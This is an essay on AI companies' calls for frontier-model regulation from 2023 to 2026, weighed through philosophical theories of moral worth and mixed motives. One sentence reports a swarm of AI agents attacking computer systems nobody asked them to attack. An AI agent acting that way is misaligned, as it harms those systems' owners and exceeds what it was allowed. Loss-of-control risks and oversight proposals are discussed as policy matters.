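# Mixed motives in AI companies' calls for regulation: moral worth, credibility and commercial interest

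## What have AI companies asked for, and why are their motives in dispute?

Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate their industry. The requests come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their leaders argue that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, that it could escape human control, and that competition pushes every company to move faster than is safe. Critics answer that the proposed rules would also serve the companies' commercial interest, meaning any expected gain to a company or its owners, including market position, reputation, recruitment and lighter regulation later. The dispute is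 therefore about motives as well as policy, and it raises the old philosophical problem of how to judge someone who does the right thing when they also benefit from it.

### Licensing and the state bills, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and independent audits. Congress did not enact these proposals, which would have applied to the builders of the largest models. Altman said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

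California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic at first offered support only if the legislature amended it, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, was the only leader of a frontier developer to endorse the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

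Lighter bills followed in 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but neither, as enacted, lets the state block a release. OpenAI still opposed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. Anthropic supported it. Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy lead, Jack Clark, also criticised it, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. OpenAI, Google and Meta also wanted federal law to override state AI rules, which is known as preemption. Anthropic opposed preemption without a federal law to replace the state rules.

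### Testing, pacing and the White House accord, 2026

Until 2026, none of these companies had backed a bill that required more than disclosure. In June of that year, Amodei asked for more. He argued that the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown beyond doubt that the risks were real, and that governments should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.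 Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that, in the same week, the company asked Congress to leave state AI rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

By July the three best-known laboratory heads had each published a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them. They disagreed mainly over who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block releases. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, much like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling in the market. Altman proposed a US-led forum, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries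 and companies and give those that complied access to frontier models and markets.

By the time Amodei published his next essay in September, AI had begun to help build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that the industry needed pacing, which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian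 ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

The White House chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it too, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, according to Rugaber, Weissert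 and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The people involved disagreed about what it had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

In October, Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's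 controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

This was narrower than the June plan, which set no condition of imminence and counted automated research among the dangers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and read it as business interests winning out over safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted that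 reply and rejected it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the text.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made public statements on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the companies as pleading for someone to slow them down or stop them. That description fits Anthropic far better than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

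Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describe what they would require of frontier developers:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
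- Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, as bank examiners do, and check that its safety practices match its descriptions of them.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to help build the next one. (Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).)
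- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

Parekh points out that the powers over training come close to a licence to train, which a government could refuse even where no harm was imminent. This is similar in substance to what Altman described to the Senate in 2023, and very different from the draft that Anthropic had circulated some weeks earlier. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

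In OpenAI's statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Parekh notes that the two men named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. This principle leaves open what any particular company would have to do.

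### The accusation

Critics of these proposals, on both sides of American politics, hold that the companies want rules that protect their own position. On the right, VandeHei and Allen report, Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), which The New Republic ran under the label "Regulatory capture", called Trump a fool for seeing no need for regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) likewise objected to the industry policing itself while Anthropic leads the race and prepares to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in the September essay that Anthropic's advocacy had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

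Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, against the public interest. A rule that raises a company's profits and also protects the public is not capture, so critics who allege capture must show that the rule works against the public interest as well as that the company would gain. The critics share a suspicion of the companies' motives but have quite different views of what the law should be. Sacks thinks the proposed rules are too heavy for small firms, Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was too light on Anthropic, and Noah wants regulation to come from someone other than the companies.

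### Credit, evidence and the merits of the rules

Some of the confusion arises because the accusation mixes three questions. The first is whether the advocates deserve moral credit, meaning the appreciation, trust or gratitude earned by acting rightly from suitable motives. The second is whether their word is good evidence. For example, when Amodei says that AI could soon escape control, how much should that persuade a listener who knows that Anthropic may gain from being believed? The third is whether the rules are good, which depends on how they would affect the public, the companies and their competitors.

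An invented case shows how the answers can differ. The largest ferry company on a lake asks the county to require a life-raft place for every passenger. The owner only wants to burden a smaller rival with the expense, and so deserves no moral credit. The owner also swears that a holed ferry would sink within ten minutes, but offers no test to support this and profits if the county believes it, so the claim is weak evidence. Yet the coroner's records show that passengers have drowned for lack of a raft, and the rule is a good one. If the owner had acted out of concern for the passengers, the owner would deserve credit, but the rule would save the same number of lives. If the owner had instead kept the selfish motive but provided test results that the county's engineers could repeat, the evidence would be much better.

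The questions partly depend on one another. When outsiders cannot check a danger for themselves, they have to rely partly on the companies' word to judge the rules. Philosophers who write about motives usually start from an act that is right, and say it has moral worth when its motive reflects well on the agent. An act can be right and useful without having moral worth, as the ferry owner's was.

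Real advocates' motives are seldom as simple as that owner's. A person has mixed motives when at least one moral motive and at least one non-moral motive lie behind the same act. An owner who wanted both to save passengers and to hurt the rival would have mixed motives. If either wish alone would have been enough to send the owner to the county, the request was also an overdetermined act, meaning one with two or more motives that would each have sufficed alone. Not all acts with mixed motives are overdetermined, because an owner might need both the concern for passengers and the prospect of profit before acting.

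The companies' own statements give grounds for suspecting mixed motives. In his September essay, Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presented this as a way to make competitors more careful. The recruiting advantage is also a commercial interest as defined here, and the essays don't show whether Anthropic would have asked for the same rules without it.

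## What does Kant's shopkeeper show about doing right for profit?

Philosophical discussions of doing the right thing for gain usually start with a shopkeeper described by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The shopkeeper could overcharge inexperienced customers. But Kant writes that where trade is busy, a prudent shopkeeper keeps one fixed price for everybody, so a child pays no more than anyone else. He serves his customers honestly because his business needs it, and Kant sees no reason to suppose that he also has any special love for them.

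Kant thought that in cases like the shopkeeper's, where people have no liking for an act and do it only for what it brings them, it is easy to distinguish self-interest from duty. He thought it was harder when people already want to do what duty requires, as in his other examples.

One example is staying alive, which Kant considers a duty but nearly everyone also wants to do. He thinks the anxious care most people take of themselves has no moral worth, because they would take it even if it were not a duty. But he thinks staying alive does have moral worth for someone who has lost all love of life through misfortune and grief, and who does it out of duty alone.

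Another of Kant's examples is people who help others because they enjoy making them happy, with no thought of vanity or advantage. Kant calls such help amiable but denies that it has moral worth. He compares it to the love of honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to lead a person to serve the public. He then imagines one of these helpers so deep in his own grief that other people's suffering no longer touches him. If he overcomes this numbness and helps solely from duty, his help has moral worth for the first time. Kant also finds moral worth in the help of a man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty.

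Kant's remark about praise and encouragement concerns sympathy and the love of honour, and he does not extend it to the shopkeeper. At an AI company, an executive who longs to be admired as a responsible leader resembles Kant's lover of honour, while one who wants the admiration because it sells subscriptions is in the shopkeeper's position.

Kant concludes only that the shopkeeper's act lacks moral worth, like the selfish ferry owner's. The shopkeeper still does what duty requires and wrongs nobody. Non-Kantians can accept this too. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly points out that John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, also thought that an agent's motive makes no difference to the morality of the act but a great difference to our opinion of the agent.

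Kant also does not mean that we should wish people disliked doing their duty. In *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, Velleman argues that we rank the things we praise, but when we esteem something we value it as special and refuse to rank it, as parents do with each of their children. On this reading, Kant can place moral worth above every other value without preferring the grieving philanthropist's help to the cheerful one's.

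### Why profit gives no moral worth

Kant explains in the preface that a morally good act must conform to the moral law and also be done for the law's sake. Otherwise its conformity is "contingent and precarious", because a non-moral motive will sometimes produce right acts and sometimes wrong ones.

The shopkeeper wants profit, and in a busy market he charges honest prices because they bring him the most. Now suppose that his is the only shop for miles and his customers are travellers who will never come back. Overcharging now brings him more profit, and he has no other reason to hold back. His motive is the same in both places, and only the difference in the market changes whether he acts honestly. Saying that his honest pricing has moral worth would give him credit for its being right, which was none of his doing. Kant similarly argues that someone who keeps promises only for fear of losing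 people's trust is following a policy of prudence, which it can sometimes be very advantageous to abandon.

A company that backs a safety rule purely for gain is in the same position. Suppose it asks the government to require outside tests of AI models because it already pays for such tests and its rivals do not. If the tests would protect people, the request is right. But if a rival found a much cheaper way to test, the company would have reason to lobby against the rule, even though the rule would protect as many people as before. In neither case would the company be acting out of concern for the public's safety. The philosopher Jessica Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, mentions a milder case, a company that promotes vegan-friendly products for profit. The result may be good, but it is not a moral achievement.

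According to Arpaly, the shopkeeper would still do right by accident even if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit lead reliably to right acts. His motive would no longer be precarious, but he would be like someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and ends up reading a fine novel by accident, because what draws that reader to the book has nothing to do with what makes it good.

Barbara Herman, whose 1981 article revived Kant's view of moral worth, had made a similar concession. As *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* quotes her, motives other than duty may produce right acts "with any degree of regularity desired", but the acts still result from a lucky match between motive and circumstances. So if safety is good for an AI company's business, the company's good conduct is more dependable, which the public has good reason to want, but its leaders deserve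 no more moral credit.

### Acting from duty

Kant held that an act gets its moral worth from the motive of duty, which means doing something because one judges it morally right or required. Herman defended this view by arguing that the motive of duty, unlike other motives, gives a person an interest in the act's being right. Isserow retells one of Herman's examples, in which someone sees an artist struggling to lift a painting outside a museum and lends a hand because they want to help. This is the right thing to do, but Herman argues that someone who simply wants to help would have been just as likely to help a thief carry the painting away.

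A wish to do right is not enough either, because a person can be badly mistaken about what is right. Arpaly describes an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim belongs to his own people. He would like to kill a certain woman but refrains because he sincerely wants to do right and she is one of his people. He deserves no praise for sparing her. Sliwa (2016) would exclude him with a stricter condition, that the agent must act both from a concern to do what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King, a philosopher at Harvard, proposed more simply in 2020 that an act has moral worth when someone deliberately does the right thing.

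Philosophers of this school would ask whether an executive who calls for regulation judged, on good grounds, that the company ought to support the rule, and acted on that judgement rather than out of sympathy alone for possible victims.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the best-known counterexample to the view that only the motive of duty confers moral worth. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, as everyone around him does, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in because he thinks it is the right thing to do, but when the chance comes, he can't. On Arpaly's reading, he can't because their time together on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He deserves praise for what he does, even though it goes against his conscience. Similarly, an executive might believe that a company's only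 duty is to its shareholders and that regulation is theft, but be unable to bring himself to fight a safety bill because people might die without it. If only the motive of duty counts, he deserves no moral credit for letting the bill pass.

Defenders of duty can reply that Huck's motives are open to interpretation. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted, and Arpaly agrees that if some blind instinct had moved him, his act would have no moral worth. Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth*, suggests another reply, that a boy of Huck's age may not yet be capable of acting from duty or against it in the full sense. Neither reply applies well to the executive, who is an adult and knows which fact about the bill moved him.

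A different complaint is that concern for duty can make an act less admirable. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife only after satisfying himself that morality permits it. Most people would think less of him for stopping to check. Some Kantians answer that love can move the man to act while his commitment to morality only sets limits on what he will do. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, doubts that this works. If every act must first be tested against those limits, the man is still checking. If the commitment comes into play only when he is about to do something wrong, it cannot explain the moral worth of what he does right. Williams's complaint has little force against executives who lobby for a law, because they have time to ask whether the law is right, and the people who will live under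 it would want them to.

### Acting on the facts that make an act right

Arpaly and Julia Markovits think that moral worth comes from responding to right-making reasons, the facts that make an act right, such as that it protects people from harm. The agent need not think of the act as right, and Markovits accepts that someone with no moral beliefs at all could act with moral worth. But the agent has to care about the facts for their own sake. Someone who helps a friend in order to look like a hero has noticed that the friend needs help, but cares about that need only as a chance to look like one.

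Arpaly adds that praise should depend on how deeply a person cares. She compares three people. One would go on helping others through a severe depression, another helps only while life is going well, and the third gives to charity because someone happened to phone on a Sunday morning when the credit card was near the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but they do not care equally. The best guide to how much people care is how much it takes to stop them, though what they notice and what distresses them are also signs.

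This changes how we judge Kant's philanthropists. The grieving man's concern for others must be deep, since it survives his grief. The naturally cold man has to force himself to help even at the best of times, so his concern looks rather shallow unless something else explains his coldness.

For Arpaly and Markovits, an executive has the right kind of motive if they want outside tests because an engineered virus could kill many people, even if they never think in terms of "duty". Arpaly would give them more credit if their concern were strong enough to persist when revenue fell.

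Critics object that good-hearted people do right only by luck. Sliwa's example is Jean, who drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her an embarrassment. If Jean could have done so only by killing the friend's ex-boyfriend, her motive would not have ruled that out. Similarly, an executive who cared only about preventing a disaster might be willing to lie to a legislature to get the rule passed.

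Isserow replies that hardly anyone's wish to help is so indiscriminate. A person who would gladly help a friend set up a computer would not gladly help her set off a nuclear bomb. Critics can say at most that a wish to help does not guarantee right action. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, tries to answer even this objection by appealing to conditional reasons. The friend's embarrassment might be a reason for Jean to act, but only if nobody gets hurt. If that conditional reason moves her, it is not just luck that she does nothing terrible. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, still objects that the approach gives moral credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, though he also rejects the rival view that people must act because the act is right.

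### Accepting both motives

Isserow's 2020 paper proposes a pluralist compromise, on which an act can have moral worth because the agent was moved either by its rightness or by the facts that make it right, and neither motive is better as such.

Huck already shows what can be said for the second motive, so Isserow invents a counterpart, Schmuck Finn, to defend the first. Schmuck had the same upbringing, but reading moral philosophy has convinced him that slavery is wrong. He still looks down on Jim, and Jim's freedom does not move him, but he helps Jim escape purely because he believes it is right. Isserow thinks this deserves praise because Schmuck has questioned his own feelings and overcome them. By the same reasoning, an executive who dislikes regulators and feels nothing for the strangers a rule would protect could deserve moral credit for concluding that the company ought to support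 the rule, and then supporting it.

Opponents say that someone like Schmuck cares about the wrong thing. In their view, a good person cares about other people, honesty and justice, and someone who cares only about doing "the right thing" has made a fetish of morality. Arpaly says that a commitment to whatever is right is "not praiseworthy in the least" if, for all the agent knows, the right thing might be to maximise the beauty of ducks. Isserow replies that this caricatures conscience as a store of rules to look up and obey. People with a mature conscience understand that others have claims on them, try to work out what those claims are, and are open to being wrong. This seems a good defence of Schmuck, but it would not help an executive who supports a safety rule because the company's published principles mention safety, and who has never asked what the rule is for.

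Conscience can also go badly wrong, so if it is enough for moral worth, a conscientious slaveholder may seem to deserve praise. Isserow points out that this problem arises only if wrong acts can have moral worth, which most philosophers deny, and that compassion can go wrong too, as when a father lets his frightened daughter skip a vaccination. This matters for AI regulation because people disagree about whether the proposed rules are right. On the usual view, an executive's sincere support for a harmful rule would have no moral worth, though Markovits allows that some wrong acts can have it. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* takes Kant to have held that people who act wrongly through faulty judgement, despite being sincere and taking proper care, have done all that morality can ask of them.

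Johnson King has since combined the two traditions in a different way. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she says that people deserve credit both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They can earn extra credit by acting on their good concerns to deliberately bring about something good. She calls this the Partial Credit Approach, because a person does not have to be perfect to be praiseworthy. On this view, an executive who truly worries about the dangers of AI but has done only a little about them would get some credit for the worry and miss most of the credit for acting on it.

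### What makes a right act accidental?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the shopkeeper does right by accident, but they disagree about what makes it an accident. One answer is that he would have acted wrongly in a different market. On this view, an act has moral worth only when the agent's motive would also have led to right acts in other circumstances. Sliwa requires the agent to know that the act is right, which partly meets this condition, because someone who knows that an act is right could not easily have been mistaken about it.

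Isserow (2019) objects that we don't normally judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances. In an example from Markovits, a woman risks her life to save a group of strangers, but would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger too. She still deserves praise for saving the strangers. Sliwa accepts this principle and uses it against rival theories. Isserow thinks Sliwa's knowledge requirement nevertheless makes moral worth depend on hypothetical cases, and makes it too hard to achieve.

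To show this, Isserow describes John, who sees a child drowning. He is unsure whether he owes it to himself not to take the risk, but he thinks it slightly more likely that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and does. He was right but did not know it, so on Sliwa's view his act has no moral worth. Sliwa softens such verdicts by finding something else to praise. She says that a man who carefully chooses a charity that turns out to make a famine worse can still deserve praise for giving away part of his income and for taking expert advice. But it would be strange to praise John for swimming towards the child and not for saving her.

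Isserow argues that hypothetical cases matter only for what they reveal about a person's actual motive. Suppose someone dives into dangerous rapids to save a pet poodle, and a bystander remarks that the rescuer would not have done it for a Great Dane. That may be true, but it takes nothing away from the rescue. A remark that the rescuer would not have jumped in if nobody had been watching is far more damaging, because it suggests that the rescuer acted only to be admired.

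Isserow therefore sets two conditions. The agent must care about the act's rightness, or about the facts that make it right, for their own sake. The agent must also act competently, which requires a justified belief that they ought to do it. The shopkeeper is competent but fails the first condition. Cara, another of Isserow's characters, fails the second. She wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, and she gives because a coin came up tails. Jean, who drove her friend to the meeting, can meet both conditions. Fearnley (2022), however, defends an account of moral worth that relies on the hypothetical cases.

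The disagreement affects how to judge a common suspicion about AI companies, that an executive who now asks for safety tests would never have done so if the company had been behind in the race. On Isserow's account, the executive could deserve moral credit even if the suspicion is correct, depending on why they would have kept quiet. If the executive is asking because the company is ahead, they are like the rescuer who wanted an audience. But an executive whose real concern for the public would have given way under the pressure of falling behind is more like the rescuer who would not have jumped in for a Great Dane. Sincere concern would still not be enough without competence. An executive who is frightened of AI, but has no good grounds for thinking that the rule they back would reduce the danger, is more like Cara with her coin.

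## If conscience and profit point the same way, does the act keep its moral worth?

Kant's shopkeeper is easy to judge because he has only one motive, but executives who ask for AI regulation may have mixed motives. Kant did not directly say in the *Groundwork* whether an act done from mixed motives has moral worth, and his readers have disagreed about it since the 1970s.

An example with numbers makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose a safety rule is right, and an executive will publicly back it only if their motives for doing so add up to at least 5 units of strength. Four executives have these motives:

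- Alma has a duty motive of 6 and a profit motive of 0.
- Bruno has a duty motive of 6 and a profit motive of 6.
- Celia has a duty motive of 3 and a profit motive of 3.
- Dev has a duty motive of 1 and a profit motive of 6.

All four executives back the rule. Bruno's act is overdetermined, because either of his motives would have been enough alone. Celia needs both motives. Dev would have backed the rule for profit alone, and his sense of duty is too weak to change what he does. A negative profit figure would mean that the rule threatened the company's profits, giving the executive a motive to oppose it. Readers who think, with Arpaly and Markovits, that moral worth comes from caring about the people a rule protects can take "duty" to stand for that concern.

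### Duty as the only motive

The strictest answer is that only Alma's act has moral worth. It takes literally Kant's claim that the grieving philanthropist's help first gains moral worth when no inclination is left to support it. Noa Latham defends this reading. According to Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Latham argues that it makes no sense to say someone has several motives for an act but is moved by only one. If Latham is right, Bruno cannot set his profit motive aside. His desire for the rule to benefit his company is then part of why he backs it, so he has not acted from duty alone.

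*Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons, 1989) quotes the standard objection to the strict reading, a joke by the poet Friedrich Schiller. A man worries that he is less than virtuous because he enjoys serving his friends, and he is told to try to despise them so that he can do his duty with aversion. An executive who accepted the strict reading would, just as absurdly, have to hope that every good rule would reduce the company's profits.

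Nicol (2000) raises a more serious problem in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*. People do not choose their inclinations, so on the strict reading an act has moral worth only if the agent is lucky enough to have no inclination towards it. Alma and Bruno are equally committed to doing right. If Alma's company launched a product that made the rule profitable, and she began to want that profit, her act would lose its moral worth even though her sense of duty was just as strong. Kant did not want moral worth to depend on such luck, so this result is especially awkward for a reading that claims to be faithful to him.

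### Duty strong enough to act alone

In one of the first articles devoted to Kant's idea of moral worth, Richard Henson (1979) argued that Kant had two models of it. He named them after the battle citation, which honours a soldier for winning a particular fight, and the fitness report, which records that a soldier is in good condition to fight. *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham, 2011) sets out the argument in detail.

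On the battle-citation model, which Henson found in the *Groundwork*, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty and her other motives are indifferent or opposed to it. Alma qualifies, although she had no strong opposing motive to overcome. An executive with a duty motive of 11 and a profit motive of −6 would be a stronger case, because she would back the rule even though it would hurt her company badly. Bruno, Celia and Dev all fail, because they also have a profit motive for backing the rule.

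Henson had a defence against Schiller's joke, although this reading looks as harsh as Latham's. The joke works only if supporting inclinations remove moral worth and acting without moral worth is a moral defect. Henson thought the *Groundwork* commits Kant to the first claim but not the second. Nobody has a duty to get into situations that call for a battle, or even a reason to wish for them. So Bruno's act lacks moral worth, but he has done nothing blameworthy, and he need not look for rules that would lose his company money.

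Henson found the fitness-report model in Kant's later *Doctrine of Virtue*. As Nicol states it, a dutiful act has moral worth if the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself, even if other motives present would also have been enough. Alma and Bruno pass this test with duty motives of 6, while Celia and Dev fail it with 3 and 1. Henson argued that in this work lacking moral worth is a defect, because some duties consist in having the right aim, but a supporting inclination does no harm. Schiller's joke therefore fails against both books, though for opposite reasons. Henson accepted that the books were inconsistent, which he attributed to Kant not having thought enough about overdetermined acts.

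The fitness report matches a common excuse for people who profit from doing right, that they would have done it anyway. Barbara Herman's 1981 reply to Henson showed that this excuse is less clear than it sounds.

Bruno's duty motive of 6 is enough if his profit motive disappears. But suppose a competitor finds a cheap way to comply, so that the rule now threatens Bruno's company as much as it used to help it. His profit motive becomes −6, which cancels his duty motive, and he stops backing the rule even though he cares about duty and profit as much as before. Herman concluded that if sufficiency means only that duty would be enough without other motives, a person who passes the test may still have done right because circumstances happened to align the motives.

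Henson could reply by requiring a duty motive strong enough to prevail even if profit opposed it. Bruno would then need a duty motive of 11. According to Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Herman objected that this turns the fitness report back into the battle citation and confuses the moral worth of an act with the virtue of the person who does it. Someone who does the right thing from duty today still deserves credit for it, even if a much greater temptation would have defeated them.

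### Duty as the motive acted on

Herman argues that the act has moral worth if duty is the motive the agent acts on. Other inclinations can be present, even strong, as long as the agent does not act on them. She took the idea from Kant's theory of action, in which people do not simply obey their strongest desire. As Nicol describes it, a person has various incentives, such as respect for the moral law, self-interest and affection. The person then treats one or more of these as a reason to act and builds it into a maxim, the principle behind the act. Only an incentive that has entered the maxim is a motive in Herman's strict sense.

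So Bruno may be pleased that the rule would make money without that being one of his reasons for backing it. His act has as much moral worth as Alma's if he backs the rule because it is right, but none if he backs it because it pays. Celia's and Dev's acts lack moral worth on any plausible account, since neither would have acted on duty without the incentive of profit.

The numbers are therefore not enough to judge Bruno's case. Two executives could both have motives of (6, 6) and deserve different verdicts. Chan, in *Acting Solely from Good Motives and the Problem of Indifference*, makes the same point with a shopkeeper who wants to charge fair prices both because he ought to and because it is profitable. The two desires are equally strong, and either could move him on its own. Chan thinks it still matters which one he acts on. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that a man who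 feels both duty and ambition can act wholly from one or the other.

Latham denies that someone can act on only one of two motives when either would have been enough, and it is hard to picture. If two people each push a car hard enough to move it, we do not say that only one of them moved it. Herman's defenders can answer that reasons are not like pushes, since a judge may dislike a defendant and still convict on the evidence alone. But the judge has rules of evidence and a written judgment to keep the dislike out, and an executive considering a bill has no similar safeguards.

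Ferguson argues that the dispute turns on Kant's theory of freedom. He agrees with Latham that Herman's position would fail if motives always work as causes, so that an agent cannot simply leave one idle, but adds that her criticism of Henson would fail too. He argues that even then we could judge whether duty determined the act, and that an act determined by duty can have moral worth despite the other motives, so we would not have to return to the sole-motive reading. On this view, Bruno's act could have moral worth, but Celia's and Dev's probably could not, because duty did not decide the matter for either of them.

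Nicol objects that Herman solves only the easier half of the problem. Herman's account covers people who have an inclination to do the right thing but act only from duty. It doesn't cover people who sincerely treat both duty and profit as reasons, because she holds that a nonmoral motive in the maxim deprives the act of moral worth. This limitation is serious for companies, because an executive who wants the board to support a safety rule will usually have to explain what the rule would do to the business. An executive who tells the directors, "This will protect people, and it will also help us", and means both, has included profit among the reasons. On Herman's view, that executive's act has no moral worth, however much they care about protecting people.

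Herman's account also gives moral worth only to acts that duty requires. When an act is merely permissible, duty can rule out bad ways of doing it but cannot be the motive for doing it. If executives are free to stay out of politics, backing the rule would have no moral worth in her sense for any of the four.

Simmons objects that Henson and Herman both treat motives as pulls of varying strength. In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone*, Kant says that everyone has both a moral incentive and an incentive of self-love, and that good people differ from bad ones in which incentive they make conditional on the other. A good shopkeeper's principle is to be honest always, while a bad one's is to be honest unless it costs him too much. Both may charge the same prices for years, and the bad one's sense of duty may even be strong enough to keep him honest when honesty brings no profit, but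 his honesty still depends on how much it costs him.

On this view, we should ask which principle Bruno has adopted instead of adding up his units. He might have decided to support rules that protect the public, or to support such rules unless they hurt the company. If he adopted the second principle, neither he nor his act has moral worth, even though his duty motive would have been enough without the profit. The same question applies to Alma, because her 6 and 0 do not show whether she would support a rule that went against her interests.

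Simmons also allows that people can abandon a principle. If a shopkeeper who has adopted the unconditional principle later corners the market and starts to cheat, her earlier honesty keeps its moral worth. Similarly, an executive who supports a rule one year and fights it the next may have been sincere the first time. Or the executive may have held the conditional principle all along, and outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

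### Duty that would survive ordinary changes

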